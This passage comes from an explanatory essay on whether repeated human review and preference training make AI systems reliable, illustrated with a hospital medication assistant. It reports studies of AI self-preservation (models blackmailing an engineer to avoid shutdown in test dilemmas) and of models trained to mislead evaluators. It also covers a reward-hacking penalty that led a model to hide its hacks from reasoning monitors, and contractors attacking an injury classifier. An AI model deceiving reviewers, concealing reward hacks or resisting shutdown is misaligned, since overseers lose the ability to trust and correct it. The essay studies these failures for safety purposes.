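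They tested the prediction about how the gain depends on the amount of data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The best achievable gain rose almost linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were simply proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted nearly as well, but a gain proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

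Aouad and colleagues also added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, and the same pattern held with a slightly looser fit. This result is encouraging about scattered reviewer mistakes, which tend to average out. It is much less reassuring about mistakes that most reviewers share, because the experiment did not include them.

### Training for approval

Gao and colleagues treat the gold judge as right by definition in their experiments. They point out that this leaves out another source of overoptimisation, the difference between what people approve and what they want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

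Suppose a share q of the assistant's drafts are failures. Reviewers approve a share a of the acceptable drafts and a share m of the failures, so the overall approval rate is

a(1 − q) + mq.

Developers want training to raise this number by lowering q, but it also rises if m rises, which means the remaining failures are harder to notice. The reward model is trained only on the reviewers' verdicts, so it can't distinguish a fall in q from a rise in m. Failures can become harder to notice without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces any feature that makes reviewers more likely to approve an output.

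In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers determined which answers were right from people who had read the passage without a time limit, and which programs were right from an average of 34 tests each. To judge the outputs, they recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 student programmers, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned higher pay. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after preference training.

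They trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how their evaluators checked code.

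| | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed doesn't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' overall error rate on the questions reached 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

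The programmers' sensitivity, defined as it was for the pharmacists, fell from about 70% to 52%. If the hospital's assistant kept failing on 40 drafts in a thousand while the pharmacists' sensitivity fell by the same amount, they would flag 21 of the failures instead of 28. Anyone counting flags would think the assistant had improved, but 19 failures would reach the ward instead of 12.

Evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they were not simply making less effort. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluators' own checks. On the reading task, the trained model invented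 more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often when arguing for a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The original result therefore probably came from the gap between approval and correctness, rather than from optimisation in general. The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because the researchers designed its reward themselves. The models were also small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. Experts with more time might have been harder to mislead, but the pharmacists are also short of time.

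Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested how several rounds of unreliable feedback affect a model. They used a small model as an unreliable supervisor for a larger one on mathematics problems, database queries and safe instruction-following. The small model wrote the larger model's first training examples, then judged pairs of the larger model's outputs for repeated rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). The initial training worked fairly well, and the larger model outperformed its supervisor. The rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse.

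DPO did improve the model when an error-free judge made the comparisons on the mathematics problems. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the drift penalty. With unreliable judgements, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation, so only a strong one was safe. But a strong penalty prevented the large changes needed to undo the errors the model had learned from its first training examples.

An alternative to DPO uses the same comparisons to correct the training data. The developers split the examples in half, train a model on each half, and have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing one. The developers replace up to 15% of the examples with preferred new answers, then retrain from the original base model, so they don't need to keep the new model close to the previous one. This method produced better models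 than DPO on all the tasks.

In a further test, people had one or two minutes to write each example and up to a minute to make each comparison. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the alternative method improved the model over two rounds, while DPO improved it slowly under a strong penalty or levelled off under a weak one. These people made mistakes mainly because they were rushed, and they still found the answers fairly easy to compare. The alternative method improves the data only if the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time, so it does not protect against faults that reviewers systematically prefer.

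### Problems that repetition hides

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that preference training undermines the review loop. Engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, which works only if the faults are visible. He compares preference training to a software company that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers fix some faults but also stop their programs from reporting others. The dashboard looks better each month, while customers run into problems that nobody at the company can see.

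In the same way, preference training corrects the faults that reviewers notice and leaves, or even favours, those they miss. This happens if reviewers overlook some kinds of error more than others, even when the AI is neither advanced nor scheming. A later round can't correct these errors if the same reviewers check in the same way. Wentworth also points to harms that testing doesn't reveal because nobody asks the right question or because the harms take too long to appear. Leaded petrol worked well in engines, but a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal its effects on people.

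Some critics object that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing. Preference training fixes some problems and hides others, and the balance depends on how well people do it and how hard the problem is. Wentworth replies that companies will fix visible problems anyway because customers complain about them, so the problems that matter are the ones that stay hidden. He has a point about high-stakes uses, where a single hidden fault can cause deaths.

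A stronger reply is that people other than those who supply the training signal can also check the outputs. Wen and colleagues discovered the hidden errors because they had answers from readers without time limits and a much larger set of tests. The hospital could have its senior panel recheck a random sample of approved drafts against full records. It could also look for delayed outcomes, such as patients admitted weeks later with the low blood counts that methotrexate poisoning causes. These checks can reveal a fault that every pharmacist passed, which the developers can then correct in the next round.

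*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence that correction against an independent measure can work. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known kinds of failure, including deception and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. Success was measured by benchmarks rather than by a person's impression. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used during development, to simulated conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But somebody had already identified each failure and built a way to measure it, and Wentworth expects that step to be missing.

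Independent checks have other limits. Delayed outcomes reveal a failure only after it has done harm, so they suit the low-stakes failures that Christiano describes better than a fatal dose. A check that works for one kind of hidden fault may also not work for another. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own preference-trained model.

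A check also stops being independent once developers train against it. Many developers read a model's written reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how training at Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to this reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

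To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the model's safety card. During training, language associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

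In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although this is only one pair of runs. A reviewer who judged progress by the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In response, Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so that people can still learn from it.

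Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly.

### Whether a correction spreads

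Even when reviewers correctly identify a failure, they see only a few examples of it. After the hospital's first round, the model might learn that one patient takes methotrexate weekly, that everyone with rheumatoid arthritis does, or that it should check the schedule of every dangerous drug. The corrected examples fit all three. The model could also learn too broad a rule, such as making all arthritis drugs weekly, which might explain the weekly azathioprine orders in the second round.

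Anthropic encountered the problem of narrow corrections when it tested its models in fictional dilemmas, some of which let them blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its post *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4, which had already had safety training. *How Anthropic aligns its models* gives as one reason that the usual feedback data came from chats and did not cover models acting as agents with tools. Behaviour approved in chats had not reliably carried over to agentic tasks.

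Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to correct this. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas helped more. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model had not faced the dilemmas itself in training. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

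The explanations in the training examples seem to matter too. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that examples of good behaviour in test-like situations reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while the same examples with ethical reasoning added reduced it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice on dilemmas achieved as much as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. If the same holds for medication orders, the pharmacists should record why a draft is dangerous as well as which draft they prefer.

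The evidence doesn't yet show that explanations solve the problem. Anthropic's post reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation, but that evaluation covers one kind of misconduct in invented scenarios. Lindsey, writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because some training materials can generalise well even though most do not, and developers can't yet tell in advance which will.

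The hospital therefore has to test each correction on cases that reviewers did not use to make it. After correcting the methotrexate drafts, it should test the assistant on other patients, differently worded instructions and other weekly drugs. It should also include daily drugs, because an assistant that scheduled every drug weekly would get a perfect score on a test of weekly drugs alone.

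## Why later rounds bring smaller gains

Developers can correct a failure only after somebody has come across it. If a failure occurs with probability p on each output, and reviewers read n outputs drawn at random from ordinary use, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n outputs are free of the failure. A failure that affects one output in 10,000 occurs once on average in 10,000 outputs, but the chance of it appearing at all is only about 63%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 outputs. Reviewers also have to recognise the failure when they see it. If they catch 70% of failures, like the hospital's pharmacists, the chance that they find this one in 10,000 outputs is about 50%.

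Common failures therefore tend to turn up first. A fault that affects two drafts in 1,000, like the daily methotrexate orders, has an 86% chance of appearing in a round of 1,000 drafts, while a fault that affects one in 10,000 has about a 10% chance.

For example, suppose the assistant's 40 failures per thousand drafts come from four groups of faults, each causing 10. The first group is a single fault that affects one draft in 100. The others are ten faults that each affect one draft in 1,000, a hundred that each affect one in 10,000, and a thousand that each affect one in 100,000. Suppose also that the pharmacists notice every failure, and that every correction removes the fault without introducing new ones. A fault then remains only if it has never appeared, so the expected failure rate after n drafts is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all the faults, where p is the fraction of drafts each fault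 affects.

| Drafts reviewed in total | Failures remaining per 1,000 drafts |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 22.6 |
| 2,000 | 19.3 |
| 3,000 | 17.6 |
| 10,000 | 12.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.7 |

Each round takes the same amount of reading, but the first removes 17.4 failures per thousand drafts, the second 3.3 and the third 1.7. At four weeks a round, reviewing 100,000 drafts would take nearly eight years, and the assistant would still exceed the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allowed for Sizewell B's protection software. The mix of faults in this example is invented, and an assistant with fewer rare faults would improve faster, but records of software faults show a similar spread.

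### Evidence from debugging software

Littlewood reproduces figures that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on faults in nine large IBM products. Adams grouped the faults by how long each would take, on average, to appear in use. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, which would appear once in 5,000 years of running. The most frequent class, faults that appeared about every 19 months, made up at most 1.1% of any product's faults.

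Weighting each class by how often its faults appear shows that fixing some classes helps far more than fixing others. In the first product listed, the two most frequent classes contain 1.9% of the faults but cause about two-thirds of the failures. The rarest class contains 34% of the faults but causes less than 1% of the failures. Removing every fault in that class would take an enormous amount of work, and few users would notice the improvement. But if one of those faults could kill someone, an operator with thousands of machines would still have reason to worry about it.

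Littlewood also shows how the gains shrink during the debugging of a single command and control system. He estimated the mean time to the next failure with a reliability growth model, a statistical model of how the failure rate falls as people find and correct faults.

| Failures seen so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
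| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Test time rose nearly twelvefold, while the time between failures rose less than fourfold. The relationship is roughly a square root, so doubling the time between failures takes nearly four times as much testing. Littlewood attributes the slowdown to two effects that reinforce each other. As a program becomes more reliable, testers wait longer to find each fault, and removing it prevents fewer failures. He reports the same pattern in every data set his research centre had analysed.

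The pattern also holds when machines do the searching. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks whether any of them makes the software being tested crash or misbehave. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected data from more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time. Finding new bugs in the same time took far more machines, and each additional bug might require doubling the number again. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the timings of recorded runs and ignored the overhead of coordination, so a real search would need more machines than they estimated.

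If progress is slow but regular, engineers may hope to calculate how many corrections it will take to reach a target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 when testers met the first bug to 0.00077 when they met the sixth. The line that best fitted the logarithms of these probabilities was

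ln pₖ = 0.2358 − 1.415k,

where pₖ is the probability per input of meeting bug k. On this model, each bug is about 4.1 times rarer than the one before.

Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The program handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per mission, so it may fail on no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. In the model, the program reaches that level after programmers remove 23 bugs. Bug 23, however, would appear only once in about 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, testers would wait about 340,000 years for it. For the other five programs, the wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

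A line fitted to six points and extended across eleven orders of magnitude is not very reliable. It may even be optimistic, since A1's last three steps reduced the failure probability by an average factor of only about 1.5. But the conclusion hardly depends on the line. However many bugs there are, the last one to be removed will be almost as rare as the target rate, and finding it would take an impossible amount of testing.

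Less extreme targets are feasible. A fault that affects one medication order in 10,000 takes an average of 10,000 drafts to appear, which is 1,250 eight-hour days of reading at an hour per draft. This is expensive, but a hospital group could do it. Most of the time goes to reading, because the assistant can write drafts much faster than anyone can check them. Butler and Finelli similarly note that software testers must work out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

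### What carries over to AI

The discovery formula holds for any system whose outputs reviewers sample at random, including AI models. Models of debugging also assume that each failure comes from a separate fault, which a programmer can find and remove without changing the rest of the program. The assistant's orders for daily methotrexate come from numerical parameters, not a line of code, and those parameters also affect its other orders. Retraining adjusts many of them at once.

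If correcting the methotrexate drafts teaches the assistant to check the schedule of every drug, a single round may remove hundreds of faults too rare for any pharmacist to have seen. Progress would then be faster than in the table of hypothetical faults, which assumes that each correction removes only one fault.

Retraining can also cause new failures. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as the AI equivalent of a repair and warn that it can degrade abilities a system already had. If the methotrexate correction caused the weekly azathioprine orders in the hospital's second round, it may have replaced a fault affecting two drafts in 1,000 with one affecting three.

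Littlewood considers bad fixes the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software. Most models treat every fix as successful or average over the occasional setback. But a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and its effect can't be predicted from earlier failures. He would therefore treat the corrected program as a new one, as a later section discusses. Extrapolation also requires the debugging process to stay the same. A new team or new features can break the trend in ordinary software, and AI developers may change the underlying model, the training method and the reviewers' instructions between rounds.

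An AI system's failure rate may therefore fall suddenly, level off or rise. Random review still finds the rare failures last, but nobody can use a curve from old software projects to predict how reliable the system will be after ten more rounds of review.

### Measuring improvement in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide some of the longest public records of AI failures in use. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves autonomous mode, often when a safety driver takes over, and is not the same as a crash.

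To turn these counts into rates, the researchers needed the exposure, meaning how much use the cars had in which they could fail. They modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven × exp(α + βt).

Here exp(α) sets the company's starting rate and exp(β) is the factor by which the rate per mile changes each month. If exp(β) is below 1, reliability is growing.

They also widened the error bars. The usual Poisson model assumes that events occur independently at a given rate, but real disengagements may cluster, perhaps because a car spent a month on difficult roads. If the variance of the counts is φ times what the Poisson model predicts, the standard error should be √φ times as large. For Waymo, φ was 2.03. The 95% intervals below use the widened standard errors.

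| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Only Cruise and Pony AI showed clear improvement with the wider error bars, though Waymo's rate had also seemed to be falling slightly without them. Pan and colleagues recommend that Waymo's testers keep monitoring rather than report progress. Even the clear trends have more than one explanation, since the companies may have changed their routes or fleets, and a disengagement count misses dangerous driving that no safety driver interrupted.

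The need to account for exposure is most obvious when a service is expanding. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. But a rate can fall without any real improvement. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving automated vehicles in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The mileage is itself an estimate, and some of the drop may be due to a 2025 change in federal rules that let companies stop reporting some very minor incidents. In California, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a downward trend per mile between late 2020 and late 2024 that chance could easily explain (p = 0.274).

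Driverless taxis are the strongest case for sustained reliability. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million of the earlier driverless miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

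It is less clear that the cars are still getting safer. Waymo's injury-crash rate was already 80% lower than that of human drivers after 7.1 million miles, according to an early comparison cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). It was 82% lower in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, and still 82% lower at 271 million. The reduction in serious-injury crashes grew from 92% to 95% between those two mileages, but the latest figure is based on only about three crashes.

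The rate per mile looks slightly better. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page listed 0.74 injury crashes per million miles over 127 million miles. Subtracting the earlier totals from the current ones gives a rate of about 0.61 for the miles added since. With only about 90 injury crashes in each period, this difference could be due to chance. The mix of cities also changed when Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to the analysis in June. Waymo appears to have kept its injury rate low through a large expansion and may still be reducing it slowly.

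Crashes are also unusually easy failures to count. A collision that injures someone or sets off an airbag needs no expert to recognise it, and the car's sensors record what happened. Even so, the IIHS researchers had to discard duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judge which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police (about 22%). They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. A medication assistant's failures are much less visible, because a patient harmed by a wrong dose may seem to be suffering from the disease the dose was meant to treat.

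### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Reviewers deciding whether to continue need some idea of what they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate gives them one based on the failures they have already found. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code, which I. J. Good drew on when he published the method in 1953.

The reviewers sort the failures in a sample of n outputs into types and count the types that appear exactly once, N₁. The chance that the next output shows a new type of failure is then approximately

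N₁ / n.

Seeing many types only once suggests that the sample missed others just as rare. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n outputs with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities over all types gives the expected number of types seen once. Dividing that number by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected chance that an output shows a type absent from the n − 1 outputs before it.

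With the four groups of hypothetical faults, pharmacists who read 1,000 drafts would see about 23 types exactly once. The estimate is therefore 23/1,000, or 2.3%, close to the 22.6 failures per thousand that would remain after they corrected every fault they had seen. They can calculate this estimate without knowing how common each fault is. If they read 10,000 drafts in a later round and find 12 types exactly once, the estimate falls to 0.12%. At 2,000 drafts a day, two or three failures a day of types that nobody had seen in review would still reach the wards.

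Small estimates are uncertain, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for the estimate that holds for any mix of types. For 10,000 drafts and 95% confidence, one part of its margin of error is already √(ln 80 / 10,000), or about 2 percentage points. This is far too wide to confirm a figure of 0.12%, so the hospital should use the estimate to decide when more review is worthwhile, not as proof that the assistant is safe.

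If no failure has appeared, the estimate is zero, which is not credible. For software, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests counting every kind of program behaviour instead of only the failures. The chance of seeing a new behaviour is then an upper limit on the chance of exposing an error. This works only if every error counts as a new kind of behaviour. The hospital could classify drafts by drug, dose and schedule, but an error such as giving a familiar combination to a patient who is allergic to the drug would not count as new.

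*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrowed these methods from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It tested them on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates had reasonably low bias, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results instead of sampling at random. Pharmacists who pick out suspicious drafts can't assume their estimates will also have low bias. They would also need to start a new count after each retraining, because the estimate describes only the version of the model they sampled.

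Böhme's estimate of the remaining risk covers only failures that the test can detect, so the hospital's estimate covers only failures that the pharmacists can recognise. If none of them knows that two drugs interact dangerously, they will never count that failure, however many patients receive both. N₁ could fall to zero while the assistant kept making the error every day. The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide failures into types. The pharmacists could count "wrong schedule" as one type or as a separate type for each drug, so they should fix the categories before they start.

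### Whether a narrow deployment makes the problem manageable

Restricting what a system does can limit its rare failures. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that no finite set of fixes can cover every way a language model might fail across all possible uses, but that a fixed, narrow deployment is manageable. They call such a deployment a patch. A patch specifies the tasks, data formats, users, sources of knowledge, safety rules and acceptance standard over a given period, much like the operating conditions in a reliability claim.

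Their evidence is that errors repeat. One catalogue sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, with most of the failures in a few of them. On a common set of programming problems, two kinds of error accounted for 86% of failures across 14 models. From figures like these, they propose that after T observed failures, the number of distinct types seen is at most

A + σ ln T,

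up to the total number that the patch allows. A and σ are constants for that patch.

Under this formula, later types take many more failures to find than the first few. If the formula describes actual discovery and not just an upper limit, finding q more types takes exp(q/σ) times as many failures. With the cautious value of σ = 1.85, five more types take about 15 times as many failures and ten more take about 220 times as many. Reviewers also have to read more outputs to find each failure as the system improves. At 40 failures per thousand drafts, the hospital would need 15,000 drafts to collect 600 failures, 15 times as many as it gets from 1,000 drafts. If the rate had fallen to ten per thousand, it would need 60,000.

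A single fix can still cover many types of failure. Giving a model a Python interpreter for calculations can reduce errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. In one cited study, this approach raised accuracy on a set of hard arithmetic problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came mainly from misunderstanding the question. Some fixes make a class of failure impossible. A constrained decoder, for example, prevents a model from producing text that breaks a required format. The hospital could similarly stop its ordering system from accepting daily methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. That rule would work for patients and wordings that no reviewer had seen, so reviewers would not have to find each case separately.

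The argument is much weaker for very high reliability. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that fixing m of C error types removes a share ln m / ln C of all errors. With 17 types, five fixes remove 57% of the errors and ten remove 81%. But to get from 40 failures per thousand drafts to one in 10,000, the hospital would have to remove 99.75% of them. By the same formula, that requires all 17 fixes, and each would have to eliminate its type completely. A broad category such as "wrong dose" could contain thousands of separate faults, including some of the rare and lethal ones. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish the categories that researchers choose from the underlying ways a system can fail, and acknowledge that nobody has measured how well the two match.

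Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence supports the logarithmic formula. They assume it and calibrate it on the final number of categories in three published catalogues. Nobody had yet plotted how many types appear as failures accumulate in a single fixed deployment. They also haven't tested the framework on agents or long-running scientific work, where new types may keep appearing faster. Finally, they distinguish the error rate per difficult decision from the chance that a whole output is correct. If an output requires many difficult decisions, each must be much more reliable, and the number of fixes needed approaches the number of types in the full catalogue.

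Narrowing the deployment is still worthwhile. An assistant that handles 50 drugs on one ward has fewer ways to fail than one that handles every drug in every department, and the pharmacists can test more of its combinations directly. But the limits have to be enforced, and conditions change as doctors prescribe new drugs, the record system is updated, or another department starts using the assistant. Even a sound rule can then become a hazard. For example, some cancer treatments use methotrexate on several consecutive days, so an ordering system that allowed it only once a week would block the correct prescription.

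## Human attackers as reviewers: the injury-filter experiment

Pharmacists who read randomly chosen orders have to wait for a rare fault to turn up. They could instead search for one by inventing patients and instructions that seem likely to cause the assistant to make a mistake. An adversarial example is an input or output that someone constructs to make a system fail, and adversarial training means training a system on such examples.

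In 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, compared the cost of finding failures by random sampling and by deliberate search, for a filter meant to keep injuries out of machine-written stories. To find one failure by random sampling, people would have to label about 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000. Contractors who searched deliberately, using special software, took 13 minutes per failure, at a cost of about $8. A commenter objected that people would also do far better than random sampling without the software. A later test confirmed this, with unaided contractors taking 20 minutes, or about $12 at the same rate of pay. Most of the saving therefore came from searching deliberately. But the failures people construct may almost never occur in ordinary use.

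Ziegler and colleagues used the filter to test how reliable a system could become if people kept attacking it and developers kept retraining it on the results.

### The task and the attacks

The researchers wanted failures that ordinary people could recognise but that could not be defined in code. A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and proposed a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a new injury. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the proposed sentence introduced one. The system sampled sentences until one scored below a set threshold, up to a limit of 100 attempts.

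In the preprint by Ziegler and colleagues, human labellers judged each sentence by its most natural reading. A sentence counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. Labellers could answer "Unsure", which the researchers treated as injurious in training because they wanted a cautious classifier.

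The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. About 10% of these were injurious, compared with 2.4% in ordinary stories, because the researchers had picked violent passages. Three rounds of attack followed.

| Round | Source of the attacks | New training examples | Share that labellers judged injurious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
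| 2 | GPT-3, a language model, paraphrasing the first round's attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | People editing injurious passages with special software | 4,904 | 62% |

The human attackers could see the classifier's score as they wrote, and had to bring it below 5% while keeping an injury in the text. In the third round, the software highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. Labellers then judged the results, and the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far.

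People had to check even the paraphrases, because rewording a sentence can remove the injury. An attempt to train a language model as the attacker failed because of the same problem. The researchers wanted injurious sentences that a classifier wrongly accepted, but the model often found harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly rejected.

### What the strict threshold achieved

For the final tests, the researchers made the threshold much stricter, so the system accepted a sentence only if the classifier's estimated probability of an injury was below about 0.2%. They chose the lowest threshold that did little harm to the writing, which they judged by asking people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. People preferred the filtered sentences in between 49.2% and 49.6% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

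According to the published version by Ziegler and colleagues, the classifiers wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences at this threshold. That matters little in a story, because the system can generate another sentence. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect such caution to be a bigger problem in tasks with less freedom. In a medication order, for example, if the filter rejects the correct dose, the system can only generate the same dose again or a wrong one.

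To measure the failure rate in ordinary use, the researchers collected 100,033 new examples from ordinary stories. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled any disagreement. The labellers found 2,447 injurious sentences, and the baseline classifier missed two of them.

Those two misses don't give the failure rate directly. In the middle of a sword fight, the language model may propose many injurious sentences before one passes, and the classifier could make a mistake on any of them. The preprint corrects for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight of 1/p, where p is the share of proposed continuations of the same prompt that the classifier accepts. If it accepts only one in ten, the sentence has a weight of 10. The estimated failure rate is then

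(total weight of accepted injurious sentences) / (total weight of all accepted sentences).

For the baseline classifier this came to 0.003%, compared with about 2.4% without a filter. The 95% interval was 0 to 0.007%, but the researchers warn that it is probably too narrow, since a single unseen miss with a large weight could raise the estimate considerably.

A rate of 0.003%, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, falls within the range that IEC 61508 sets for its most demanding level. The baseline classifier reached this rate with ordinary training data and a strict threshold, before any adversarial training, but contractors could still fool it in 13 minutes.

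### What the attacks changed

To isolate the effect of the attacks, the researchers trained four classifiers on the same number of examples, replacing some of the ordinary ones with each round's attacks in turn. Of the 2,447 injurious test sentences, the baseline and the last two classifiers each missed two, and the second classifier missed three. Adversarial training did not measurably change reliability on ordinary stories.

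The test could hardly have revealed an improvement, because the baseline missed only two sentences. A classifier no better than the baseline would miss none in about 14% of tests this size by chance. The labels were also uncertain. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 of the test examples, and the researchers considered only one of the four different sentences that the four classifiers missed between them to be clearly injurious.

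Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed for each successful attack. The contractors attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one it was, and other people checked that their successful examples really contained injuries. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the software.

| Average minutes per successful attack (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
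| --- | --- | --- |
| With the software | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the software | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

The software made attackers about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The tenfold speed-up reported in the preprint came from an informal trial with one contractor.

The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions. The attacks that fooled it worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, so most of its remaining faults had been there from the start rather than introduced by retraining.

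### The researchers' reassessment

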